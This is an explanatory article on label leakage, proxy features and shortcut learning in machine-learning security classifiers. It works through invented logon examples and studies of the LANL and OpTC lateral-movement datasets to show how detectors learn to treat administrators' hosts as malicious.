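# Label leakage and proxy learning in security classifiers

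## What label leakage, proxies and shortcuts are

A security classifier is a model that labels an event, file, network connection or text as malicious or benign. Developers train it on labelled past examples and test it on others they held back. Label leakage is information that reveals an example's label only because of how the data was collected, labelled or split. The term does not refer to leaks of private data. A classifier that learns from such information can score almost perfectly in the laboratory and then fail on a working network, because the information is specific to the dataset.

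In an invented example, the account jmeier logs on over the network at 02:14 from the workstation WS-114 to the file server FS-02, and the attempt succeeds. Both machines are hosts, meaning computers on a network. The logon record has fields for the time, account, source, destination and outcome, and a program turns these into the features that the model takes as input. In the training data the record also has a label, here "malicious", because it matches an entry in the activity log of a red team, people hired to attack the network as an exercise. On a working network nobody supplies a label. The model computes a score between 0 and 1, say 0.93, and if the score passes a threshold, an analyst receives an alert. The analyst then opens the record, looks at what else the account did that night and perhaps calls its owner, which can take as long for a false alarm as for a real one.

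### Measuring a classifier when attacks are rare

Suppose the model scores 100,000 logons, of which 100 are malicious. The counts in this table are also invented.

| Alert threshold | Malicious logons flagged | Benign logons flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 400 | 16.7% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1,905 | 4.75% | 95% | 1.9% |
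| 0 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the analyst receives 480 alerts, 80 of them real. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, 80/480. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert, 80/100. The false positive rate is the share of benign records that raise an alert, 400/99,900. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.28 here.

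Accuracy, the share of all records that the model gets right, is 99.58% at the same threshold. A program that never raises an alert would catch nobody but have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it would get 99,900 of the 100,000 records right.

Two further measures need no fixed threshold. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a random malicious record scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall. Each row of the table contributes the recall it adds times its precision, so AP is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.15 × 0.0475 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.31. Guessing would give about 0.001, the share of attacks in the data. Joining the same four points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.97. The AUC is much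 higher because it compares the 400 false alarms with 99,900 benign logons, while AP compares them with the 80 real alerts, which is much closer to what an analyst sees in practice.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues give a similar warning in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They point out that with one attack per hundred benign records, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate still produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects. They recommend precision and recall for rare events, but caution that both mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. The invented example shows this for precision, which rises from 17% to more than 99% when the same model is tested at the same threshold on 100 malicious and only 100 benign logons.

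However, no performance measure reveals leakage. If the test records contain the same clue to the label as the training records, average precision rises along with the other measures.

### Leakage in the data, shortcuts in the model

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), ties legitimacy to an explicit statement of the model's purpose. For example, a field in the logon record that counts password resets in the week after the logon is good evidence for an investigator who reconstructs an intrusion months later. The same field is leakage for a model that must raise an alert within a minute, because the week it covers has not yet passed.

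A later taxonomy by Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised in DataEval's *Data Leakage*, describes two kinds of leakage. Either the training and test sets are not cleanly separated, or the test set does not come from the population the developers make claims about. The second kind broadens the idea considerably, because it includes a technically clean test run on the wrong network.

A proxy is a feature, such as a host's role, that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the attack behaviour. A shortcut is a decision rule in a trained model that relies on leakage or a proxy and fails when the environment (the network, site, period or collection process that the data come from) changes. Because leakage and proxies are properties of the data and a shortcut is a property of the model, a dataset can contain leakage or proxies without a particular model learning a shortcut from them.

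The use of "shortcut" in this sense owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper groups decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on a test set drawn at random from the same source, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training set. Shortcuts work on the random test set but fail on the systematically different data. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with this arrangement, but does no better than guessing when the shapes swap places, because it learned position and ignored shape. A test set with the original arrangement could not have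 revealed this, since a rule based on position and a rule based on shape would get the same score.

Their medical example is closer to security. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia, the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. A security classifier can do the same with a host or a subnet.

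Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the training objective, which rewards any feature that separates the classes in the available data, whether or not it defines them. They add that a larger dataset does not by itself fix this. An experiment in *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) suggests that a model readily relies on fields it could do without. A neural network that classified network traffic with the IP addresses hidden reached 93.6% accuracy. When the experimenters also hid connection bookkeeping fields (port, sequence and acknowledgement numbers) at test time, accuracy fell to 50.2%. A network trained without those fields reached 91.1%. Some of the 43-point drop probably occurred because the first network was given inputs unlike any in its training, so the drop overstates its dependence on the fields. But the 91.1% result shows that most of the accuracy was available without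 them.

### Three routes to a shortcut

**The field used for labelling stays in the data as a feature.** If the builders of a logon dataset mark records as malicious by looking up the accounts that the red team used, and then leave the account name in the data, a model only has to memorise those names. *SoK* (2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge"), an audit of datasets for classifying encrypted traffic, tests such rules. In the dataset CipherSpectrum, a rule that uses only the server name, which a browser usually sends unencrypted when it opens a connection, reaches a balanced accuracy of 95%. Balanced accuracy is recall averaged over the classes, and guessing would give 2.4%. The effect varies widely between datasets, and the same kind of rule reaches only 4% on CSTNET, where guessing would give 0.8%. CipherSpectrum contains ordinary browsing and no attacks, but the audit found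 that an evaluation of a malicious-traffic detector used it as the class of unknown traffic.

**The same session or host falls on both sides of the split.** The way the data is split can cause leakage even when every field is legitimate. Suppose a red team's script produces 300 nearly identical logons from one host in an hour. A random 80/20 split puts about 240 of them in the training set and about 60 in the test set, and a model that memorises the pairing of host and account gets the 60 right. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review, describes how overlapping time windows in industrial control system data can put neighbouring moments of one scenario in both sets and so inflate F1 and AUC. To avoid this problem, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) splits the data by whole recordings for its main test, and uses the conventional random split only to measure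 the inflation.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained language models to find vulnerable code and deliberately added 20% of the test data to the training data. F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. This experiment leaked actual test records, whereas neighbouring records from one session are only similar to one another, so the gain from them will depend on how similar they are.

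**A proxy is available in deployment, but its link to the label is unstable across environments.** Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion dataset in which a large fraction of the attacks come from one region of the network, so the model learns a range of IP addresses instead of an attack pattern. A model that treats administrators' machines as malicious because the red team worked from them makes the same kind of mistake. These features contain no future information and are present in every live record, so using them may not count as leakage under a strict reading of the definition by Kaufman and colleagues. Arp and colleagues concede that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, depending on the objective, and they ask developers to state the objective beforehand. On a single network whose attackers keep to one address range, the rule works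 until they change addresses.

The three routes need different fixes. Deleting the account name fixes the first dataset, provided that no other field encodes it, and keeping each session whole when splitting the data fixes the second. An unstable proxy can go undetected with any split of one network's data, so detecting it requires data from another environment.

### Label errors, drift and evasion

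Label errors can also make a classifier perform poorly in use. An example is a red-team logon labeled benign because nobody recorded it. Leakage can occur even when every label is correct, because the model can predict the labels from information that won't help it detect attacks in use. Both problems occur when a dataset's builders label everything a compromised host sends as malicious. This mislabels the host's routine traffic and also lets the model predict the label from the host's identity.

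Drift is change in the world after training, such as new malware or a reorganised network. It can lower the accuracy even of a model that learned real attack behaviour. Drift and leakage are hard to measure separately, as *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows for models that sort malware into families from pictures of the files. Its experiment trained models on samples that had appeared by January 2020, tested them on samples from the next sixteen months, and compared the results with random splits of matching size. Accuracy was 25 points lower under the time split, but that split also removed most of the leakage, so the drop combines both effects. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of Android malware classifiers, finds that one model's score on one dataset also depends on the date at which evaluators split the data, and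 calls this "temporal luck". Lower accuracy on later data is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model uses one.

Evasion requires an opponent who changes behaviour to escape detection, whereas a shortcut fails without one, as soon as the model is used on another network. Shortcuts also make evasion easier. Arp and colleagues note that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade, and an intruder facing a detector that relies on IP ranges only has to connect from a different range.

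### How often reviewers have found these faults

The best-known count, which Arp and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, is now old. It covers 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, published from 2011 to 2020 according to *Taking the Red Pill* by Arp, Quiring and colleagues. The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples of successful applications of machine learning to a wide range of problems, including malware and network intrusion. The papers are not a random sample of the field, so the shares describe only these 30. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently and then discussed it in the presence of a third, who could settle disputes. When in doubt they chose the milder rating, and they counted a paper as free of a bias if its authors had corrected it or narrowed their claims. Agreement before the discussions was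 high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was fully present in 60% of the 30 papers reviewed and at least partly present in 90%. For data snooping, which is training with information that would not be available in practice, the shares were 57% and 73%. Spurious correlations, the category nearest to shortcuts, were present in six papers (20%). That figure may well be too low, because the reviewers often could not judge this when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions. Of the 135 researchers contacted about their own papers, 49 replied, and their agreement with the findings averaged 63%. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a republication that repeats the same percentages from the same 30 papers, so it is not newer evidence.

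A more recent count covers a neighbouring field, deep reinforcement learning for security, in which a model learns by trial and reward. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found an average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper across 66 papers, but their list of 11 pitfalls is specific to that method and offers little information about leakage.

Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers centred on large language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Data leakage was clearly present in 20.8%, partly present in 6.9% and likely in another 37.5%, for a total of 65.2% (another passage of the same paper gives 57%). Spurious correlations were clearly present in 5.6%, and in about 31% when partial and likely cases are included. Most of the cases in both totals are "likely" ones. For leakage, that category includes cases where the test data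 was on the public internet before the model's training cutoff, so it was probably in the training data, though nobody can check. Arp and colleagues had no such category, and many of the newer papers do not build classifiers, so we cannot tell from the two sets of percentages whether practice has improved.

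## How a classifier learns to treat admin hosts as malicious

An admin host is a host from which administrators manage other machines. It may be an administrator's own workstation or a jump server, which staff must pass through to reach sensitive systems. Its normal work looks much like lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised host to get into another on the same network. In both cases an account on one machine opens sessions on many others, often with the same software. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) names several tools used for this: Windows Management Instrumentation, which runs commands on remote Windows machines, and the remote-session protocols RDP and SSH. He notes that detection rules for such tools may produce many false alarms on networks where administrators use them legitimately.

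So the two are hard to tell apart even with good data. Training data often make the problem worse, because the way people collect and label them links the host's role to the label "malicious". Dataset studies support this mechanism, but the example below is invented.

### Four ways the role becomes tied to the label

The malicious examples often come from a red team, which tends to work from a few machines. Once the team controls an administrator's workstation, it can reach most of the network from there and has little reason to move. Hundreds of malicious logons then share one source. *A Machine Learning Approach for RDP-based Lateral Movement Detection* (Bai, Bian and colleagues, 2019) traced every red-team event in the Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) logon dataset to four hosts. The dataset identifies hosts only by code, so it shows that the label is linked to particular machines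 but not what role those machines had.

Organisations without a red-team record may take their labels from detection rules or from the tickets that analysts open after an alert. If a rule reacts to remote-administration tools such as RDP, the label mostly records who used those tools. Bai and colleagues found RDP in five of the nine intrusions they surveyed, but administrators also use it every day. A model trained on such labels learns to imitate the rule, and it will score well on a test set labelled by the same rule. Analysts can check each alert by hand and discard the false ones, but attacks that raised no alert stay in the data as benign, so the confirmed attacks are mostly those that used administrators' tools.

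Labels taken from an anomaly detector have a similar problem. *Hopper* (2021), which describes a system for detecting lateral movement, estimates that alerting on every logon between machines with no recent history of contact would have produced over 24,000 alerts, more than 1,600 a month. Harmless causes included on-call staff maintaining machines they rarely touched.

The link can arise even if attackers do not favour admin hosts, because the benign data may contain few examples from them. Collectors may install logging software on office workstations but not on the machines that hold sensitive credentials. In a simulated network, scripts may imitate people reading mail and opening documents, but not administrators. Larroche reports that the OpTC dataset, which the US defence research agency DARPA released from a simulated network, has no system logs from any server. When benign records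 from admin hosts are scarce, even a moderate number of attacks from these hosts makes the admin role look like strong evidence of an attack.

Host-based labelling marks everything a compromised host sends as malicious. When the host is an administrator's, this includes software updates and password resets, so a model scores better by learning to recognise ordinary administration. In OpTC, this method labels about 25,000 flows (summary records of single network connections) as malicious, while Larroche found 1,359 by combining earlier labels with manual inspection.

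Better labels can remove errors that come from rules, tickets or host-based labelling. But if the red team used only one workstation, or the dataset includes too few administrators, the admin role remains linked to malicious activity in the data even when every label is correct.

### A worked example

The following counts are invented. They describe a training set of 100,000 logons and a later period of use on a live network.

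| Source of the logon | Training: malicious | Training: benign | In use: malicious | In use: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin host | 950 | 99 | 2 | 50,000 |
| Any other host | 50 | 98,901 | 18 | 950,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The rule "a logon from an admin host is malicious" flags 950 + 99 = 1,049 logons in the training data. Its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%, and its precision is 950/1,049, or 90.6%. It classifies 950 + 98,901 = 99,851 of the 100,000 records correctly, an accuracy of 99.85%. A test set drawn at random from the same data would give nearly the same figures.

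In use, the rule flags 50,002 logons, of which two are attacks. Recall falls to 10% (2/20) and precision to 0.004% (2/50,002), but accuracy is still 95%.

The shortcut causes only part of the fall in precision. Attacks make up 1% of the training data but about 0.002% of live logons, and that difference alone would lower any detector's precision. If the rule had kept its recall of 95% and its false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged 19 attacks and 1,000 benign logons, for a precision of 1.9%. Precision fell further, from 1.9% to 0.004%, because the role no longer predicts attacks as it did in training.

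The likelihood ratio measures this change. It divides the share of malicious records that have a feature by the share of benign records that have it, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is no evidence either way. For an admin host, the ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950 in training and 0.10/0.05 = 2 in use. The share of attacks that come from admin hosts fell by a factor of 9.5, from 95% to 10%, and the share of benign logons that come from them rose by a factor of 50, from 0.1% to 5%, so the ratio fell by a factor of 9.5 × 50 = 475.

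The poor sample of benign logons therefore skewed the classifier more than the red team's habits did. If the red team had used admin hosts for only 10% of its logons, as attackers did once the classifier was deployed, the same benign sample would still have given a ratio of 0.10/0.001 = 100.

### Adding a genuine sign of attack

Suppose the model also has a feature that reflects attack behaviour, such as whether a program on the source host read stored passwords from memory shortly before the logon. This feature is present in 80% of malicious training logons and 1% of benign ones. Within each class, it is equally common on admin hosts and other hosts, so it is independent of host role given the label.

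Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, starts from the odds of an attack in the training data and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio per feature:

- The starting odds are 1,000/99,000 = 0.0101.
- The ratio for the role is 950 for an admin host and 0.05/0.999 = 0.0501 for any other host.
- The ratio for the behaviour is 0.80/0.01 = 80 if it is present and 0.20/0.99 = 0.202 if it is absent.

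The odds for an administrator's normal logon are 0.0101 × 950 × 0.202 = 1.94. Odds o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), so the score is 1.94/2.94 = 0.66. The odds for a suspicious logon from an ordinary laptop are 0.0101 × 0.0501 × 80 = 0.0405, and the score is 0.0405/1.0405 = 0.04.

The table compares the scores for all four combinations with the actual chance of an attack in deployment. The last column assumes that the behaviour feature is as common in live attacks as in training attacks, and likewise for benign logons.

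| Source | Behaviour | Model's score | Chance of an attack in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin host | Suspicious | 0.999 | 0.32% |
| Admin host | Normal | 0.66 | 0.0008% |
| Ordinary laptop | Suspicious | 0.04 | 0.15% |
| Ordinary laptop | Normal | 0.0001 | 0.0004% |

The model ranks the administrator's normal logon as far more malicious than the suspicious logon from the laptop. But in deployment, the laptop logon is about 190 times as likely as the administrator's to be an attack.

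The score accurately describes the training data. The suspicious behaviour is missing from 190 of the 950 malicious admin logons and from 98 of the 99 benign ones. Of these 288 normal-looking logons, 190 (66%) were malicious.

With an alert threshold of 0.5, the model flags every logon from an admin host and no others. The role rule does the same, so adding a good feature has changed no alerts. A rule that used only the behaviour would have looked worse in the laboratory, with 80% recall and 45% precision (800/1,790). In use, it would find 16 of the 20 attacks among 10,016 alerts. Its precision would be only 0.16%, but that is forty times the role rule's, and its recall would be eight times as high.

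The false alarms may also lead analysts to miss real attacks. Analysts who receive 50,000 alerts about administrators are likely to exempt admin hosts from alerting altogether, and then nobody will see the two attacks that do come from those hosts.

### Why training prefers the role

A decision tree splits the data on whichever feature leaves the least uncertainty about the label. It can measure uncertainty as entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of malicious records. With p = 0.01, the entropy is 0.081 bits. Splitting on the role leaves an average of 0.011 bits, an information gain of 0.070, while splitting on the behaviour leaves 0.039 bits, a gain of 0.042, so the tree splits on the role first.

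A second split on the behaviour does not correct this. The classifier still labels normal-looking admin logons malicious, because 190 of them are malicious and 98 are benign. Suspicious logons from other hosts include about 989 benign ones and 40 malicious ones, so it still labels them benign.

Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Because the two features are independent within each class, each feature's best-fitting weight is the logarithm of its odds ratio. This is ln[(950 × 98,901)/(50 × 99)] = 9.85 for the role and ln(80/0.202) = 5.98 for the behaviour. On the live network, the right weight for the role would be 0.75. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add to prevent overfitting, would shrink both weights regardless of which feature remains predictive on other networks.

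In both cases the classifier relies on the role because it is the better predictor in the training data. Neural networks can also rely on a feature that is easier to learn even when another predicts better, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated an extreme form of this bias with synthetic data. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One feature needed only one piece, but noise limited it to 95% accuracy. The others placed the two classes in seven alternating bands and predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers shuffled the easy feature between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had ignored the banded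 features. The same networks learned the banded features and reached 100% when the easy feature was removed.

The same happened with pictures in which a handwritten 0 or 1 sat above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the effect is widespread, but they showed it only on data they built for the purpose.

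A yes-or-no column for "admin host" is as simple as a feature can be, because a single threshold separates its two values. To detect a real sign of lateral movement, a neural network may have to combine the user account, the machines it usually uses and the order of recent events. If neural networks tend to learn the simplest useful feature, the classifier would rely on the admin-host column even if the combination predicted attacks somewhat better.

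### How far simplicity bias explains the problem

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) later made the claim more precise by separating how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a model can extract it. It defines bias as reliance on a shortcut beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier. Linear models had little bias by this measure. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. When the experimenters amplified a shortcut's signal 64-fold, networks relied on it too much, although it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time.

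By that standard the logistic regression above is unbiased, because the optimal classifier for its training data also relies on the role. Even a network without simplicity bias would learn to flag administrators from these 100,000 logons. Simplicity bias is the main explanation only when the behaviour is at least as predictive as the role and the model still makes little use of the behaviour.

The scale of the inputs also affects which features a model relies on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model trained by gradient descent on a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability α. The model favours the spurious feature when βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, where βₛ and β꜀ are the numerical sizes of the spurious and core features. With α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about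 1.11 times as large as the core feature. A raw count of several hundred logons is far larger than that relative to a behaviour flag of 0 or 1. Putting the features on a common scale removes this advantage but not the spurious feature's correlation with the label.

Simplicity bias can help or hurt, depending on which feature is dominant. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on images of digits that also contain a misleading pixel. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature. Muon, which learns the features more evenly, did better when the pixel was bright.

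The bias also depends on the design of the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside a network) with ones fitted to each dataset. On 16 tabular datasets, which have rows and columns as logon records do, this closed the gap between plain neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports a training method that overcomes spurious correlations in simple settings. But when he tried to diversify groups of language models, they did not perform significantly better than groups that differed only at random.

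More data can help if a model of attack behaviour predicts the labels better than the role rule does. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Describing the labels of N records takes L + N × D bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the number of extra bits per record needed to correct its imperfect predictions. A complex model that predicts better gives a shorter total than a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If a model of attack behaviour took 5,000 more bits to describe than the role rule and saved 0.01 bits per record (both figures are invented), it would give the shorter total after 500,000 records.

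The argument works only if the behaviour predicts the training labels better than the role does. It predicts them worse in the invented logons, so adding more logons from the same exercise would never cause the switch. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, in which a model finds it worthwhile to learn complicated clues about the environment from a large dataset that it would ignore in a smaller one. They tested the theory on images of coloured digits. If it carries over to logs, a model with enough data could infer a role that its developers thought they had removed.

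### The role survives deletion of the host name

Developers who notice the problem may delete the host name and the role column. The remaining fields can still reveal the role, because a host's role affects nearly everything it does on the network.

Some of these clues are obvious, such as connections to port 3389 (RDP) or port 22 (SSH), which suggest remote management, and account names like adm-jmeier, where the prefix indicates an administrator. The time of a logon is also a clue, because maintenance often takes place at night or at weekends. The authentication protocol can be another, because organisations sometimes disable the older protocol NTLM for highly privileged accounts, as *Multilayer Block Models for Exploratory Analysis of Computer Event Logs* (2022) points out.

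Kent and Liebrock (2013), in *Differentiating User Authentication Graphs*, drew a graph for each of 9,339 accounts at LANL, with computers as points and four months of authentications as links. The median administrator's graph contained 49 computers, against 18 for other users. A logistic regression that used only the size and shape of the graphs recognised administrators with an AUC of 0.88. At a false positive rate of 10%, it found about 80% of the administrators. Administrators were so few that roughly three out of four flagged accounts would have belonged to other users. A classifier could still use this correlation as a shortcut, even though it identifies administrators only weakly. The study classified accounts rather than hosts, so its results apply to hosts only to the extent that administrators keep to their own machines.

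*Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns* (Tan, Poletto and colleagues, 2026) groups the hosts themselves, using only the list of machines that each host had contacted. Although it was posted recently, the work dates from the period of the Code Red and Nimda worms. On a company network of 110 hosts, the algorithm's grouping agreed with the administrator's on 84% of all pairs of hosts, but mostly on pairs that both kept apart. Of the pairs that the algorithm put together, 77% had the same role. However, it put together only 39% of the pairs that shared a role, so it split most roles across several groups. It placed four engineers' machines with those of the sales staff, probably because the engineers were managers who no longer wrote code.

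Developers often deliberately give classifiers information that correlates with a host's role. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) recommends features that profile a host over a recent period, such as its rate of new connections and the number of distinct ports it contacts. The tutorial calls these features crucial for detecting scanning and lateral movement, so developers cannot simply drop everything that correlates with the role.

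Extending the invented example shows how strong the indirect route can be. Suppose that 60% of logons from admin hosts use a remote-management port, compared with 2% of logons from other hosts, and that 70% of logons from admin hosts come from a host that has contacted more than 20 machines that day, compared with 3.5% of logons from other hosts. Assume that both clues are related to attacks only through the host's role, and that they are independent of each other once the role is known.

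Both clues then appear together in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of admin logons and in 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.07% of others. In training, 95% of malicious logons come from admin hosts, so the pair appears in 0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.0007 = 39.9% of them. It appears in 0.001 × 0.42 + 0.999 × 0.0007 = 0.11% of benign logons, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 357. On the live network, admin hosts produce 10% of malicious logons and 5% of benign ones, so the pair appears in 4.26% and 2.17% of them, a ratio of about 2. The ratio falls almost as much as it did with the role column in place, even though the role is not an input to the model.

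### When the role is legitimate evidence

A serious objection is that attackers do want administrators' machines, so perhaps a model should treat those machines with suspicion. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder uses the privileges of whoever is logged in to a compromised host to reach further hosts. *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) starts from the related risk that servers often keep copies of users' credentials, which a thief can use to hop between computers. Kent and Liebrock are particularly concerned about administrators' credentials, because every additional machine an administrator logs in to is another place to steal them.

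The objection is partly right. In the invented live network, the role has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a good model should use it. A logon from an admin host has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 50,000 for logons in general. An analyst could reasonably use that difference to choose which of two otherwise similar alerts to open first. The difference cannot justify an alert by itself, and it does not support a likelihood ratio of 950.

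The research on stolen credentials also suggests a feature that the model did not learn, which is whether a privileged account is being used on a machine where it does not belong. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials from a server may make the next malicious logon from that server, using the administrator's account. A model that has learned "admin host means malicious" could give this logon a low score because the server is not an admin host. A model that compared each machine's behaviour with its role could do better. The product that Tan and colleagues describe worked this way. If an engineer's machine suddenly connected to the sales database, the mismatch with its group could be cause for alarm.

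To tell a real risk from an accident of one dataset, developers can check the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio separately. The denominator is the share of ordinary logons that come from admin hosts, which any organisation can measure without attack data. If the developers in the example had used the live share of 5% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would have dropped from 950 to 0.95/0.05 = 19 before they deployed the model.

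The other half, the share of attacks that come from admin hosts, is much harder to estimate. If one team produced all 950 malicious logons in one exercise, they reflect a single decision about where to work. The effective sample size is then closer to one, and a standard confidence interval around 95% would be far too narrow. The LANL labels have the same limitation, since Larroche notes that they all belong to one simulated intrusion. A credible estimate needs separate intrusions by different attackers, preferably on different networks. If the ratio were 2, 3 and 1.5 on three networks, a developer could use it with some confidence. If it were 950, 12 and 0.4, the role would have no stable relation to attacks, even though the first network alone would suggest a strong one.

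Even then, "admin host" has to mean the same thing at every company. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019) sorts the privileged accounts of one company network into five groups, ranging from domain administrators, who hold the highest level of privilege, to help-desk staff who reset passwords. An intruder gains far more from a domain administrator's account than from a help-desk account, and the two leave different traces in the logs. The risk measured for admin hosts at a company where most of them belong to the help desk may therefore be a poor guide to the risk at a company where most are jump servers.

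## Host identity in the two main lateral movement datasets

Researchers usually test lateral movement detectors on two public datasets, LANL and OpTC. LANL covers 58 days on a real network, with a red team active for part of that time. OpTC covers nine days on a simulated network with three staged attacks. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a recent paper on automated responses to intrusions, still calls LANL "the definitive proving ground" for this task. The attacks in LANL come from so few machines that a model can score well just by recognising those machines. In OpTC, a common labelling method has a similar effect.

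### How LANL labels its attacks

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* describes a dataset of about 1.65 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. The events include logons, program starts and stops, DNS lookups, and network flows. Each computer keeps the same code name throughout, so a model can learn to recognise it.

A separate file lists the red team's logons, each with its time, account, source computer and destination computer. Researchers mark records in the authentication log as malicious if they match these values. The source computer therefore helps determine the label and is also an ordinary field that a model can use. The three sample lines on the laboratory's page show three different accounts logging on to three different destinations, all from the host C17693.

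The labels are also incomplete. *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, FKIE-CAD's summary of the dataset, reports that the red team used stolen credentials and that the data may contain other traces of compromise that nobody has validated. Some records treated as benign may therefore be part of the attack.

Larroche's July 2026 version of the data has only 702 malicious logons among about 370 million remote logons, or one in 526,000.

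### Testing models without the host name

Bai and colleagues traced all the red-team events to four source hosts and used this finding to criticise a model that Kaiafas and colleagues published in 2018. That model combines several classifiers that vote on each logon, and the source host is one of its features, so it could simply learn to flag the four hosts.

To test this, Bai and colleagues built a new dataset of RDP sessions. They wanted to use the length of each session as a feature, but found no logoff events in the original data. They took their benign sessions from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Unified Host and Network Dataset*, which covers about 90 days on the same network. It records logoffs but has no red-team activity. The two datasets use different codes for the same computers, so the researchers could not simply join them. They inserted the attacks as follows:

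1. They replaced each attack's source host with a host chosen at random from the benign data.
2. They replaced each pair of account and destination with a random pair from the benign data.
3. They drew a length for each malicious session from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the benign sessions.
4. They kept the original timestamps and added the altered records to the benign ones.

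This produced 56,837 sessions, about 750 of them malicious. The researchers then compared their own model, a boosted ensemble of decision trees, with their reimplementation of the model by Kaiafas and colleagues. They ran each model with all its features and again without the account, source host and destination host.

| Model | Fields | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | All | 99.87% | 99.73% |
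| Bai and colleagues | Without account, source and destination | 99.87% | 99.47% |
| Kaiafas and colleagues | All | 100% | 98.67% |
| Kaiafas and colleagues | Without account, source and destination | 100% | 90.66% |

The older model lost eight percentage points of recall, or about 60 attacks, so it had relied partly on the three fields. It still detected nine in ten attacks without them, and the newer model lost almost no recall. Either the remaining fields describe the attack well, or they still identify the host.

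The second explanation is plausible. *RDP-based Lateral Movement detection using Machine Learning* (Bai, Bian and colleagues, 2021) lists all the features, including the average length of all sessions from the same source host and similar averages for the account and the destination. The researchers deleted the names but kept these averages. Every session from one host has the same source-host average, which few other hosts are likely to share exactly. If the average for an attack host were 1,843.7 seconds (an invented figure), a decision tree could isolate that host with one threshold just below this value and another just above it.

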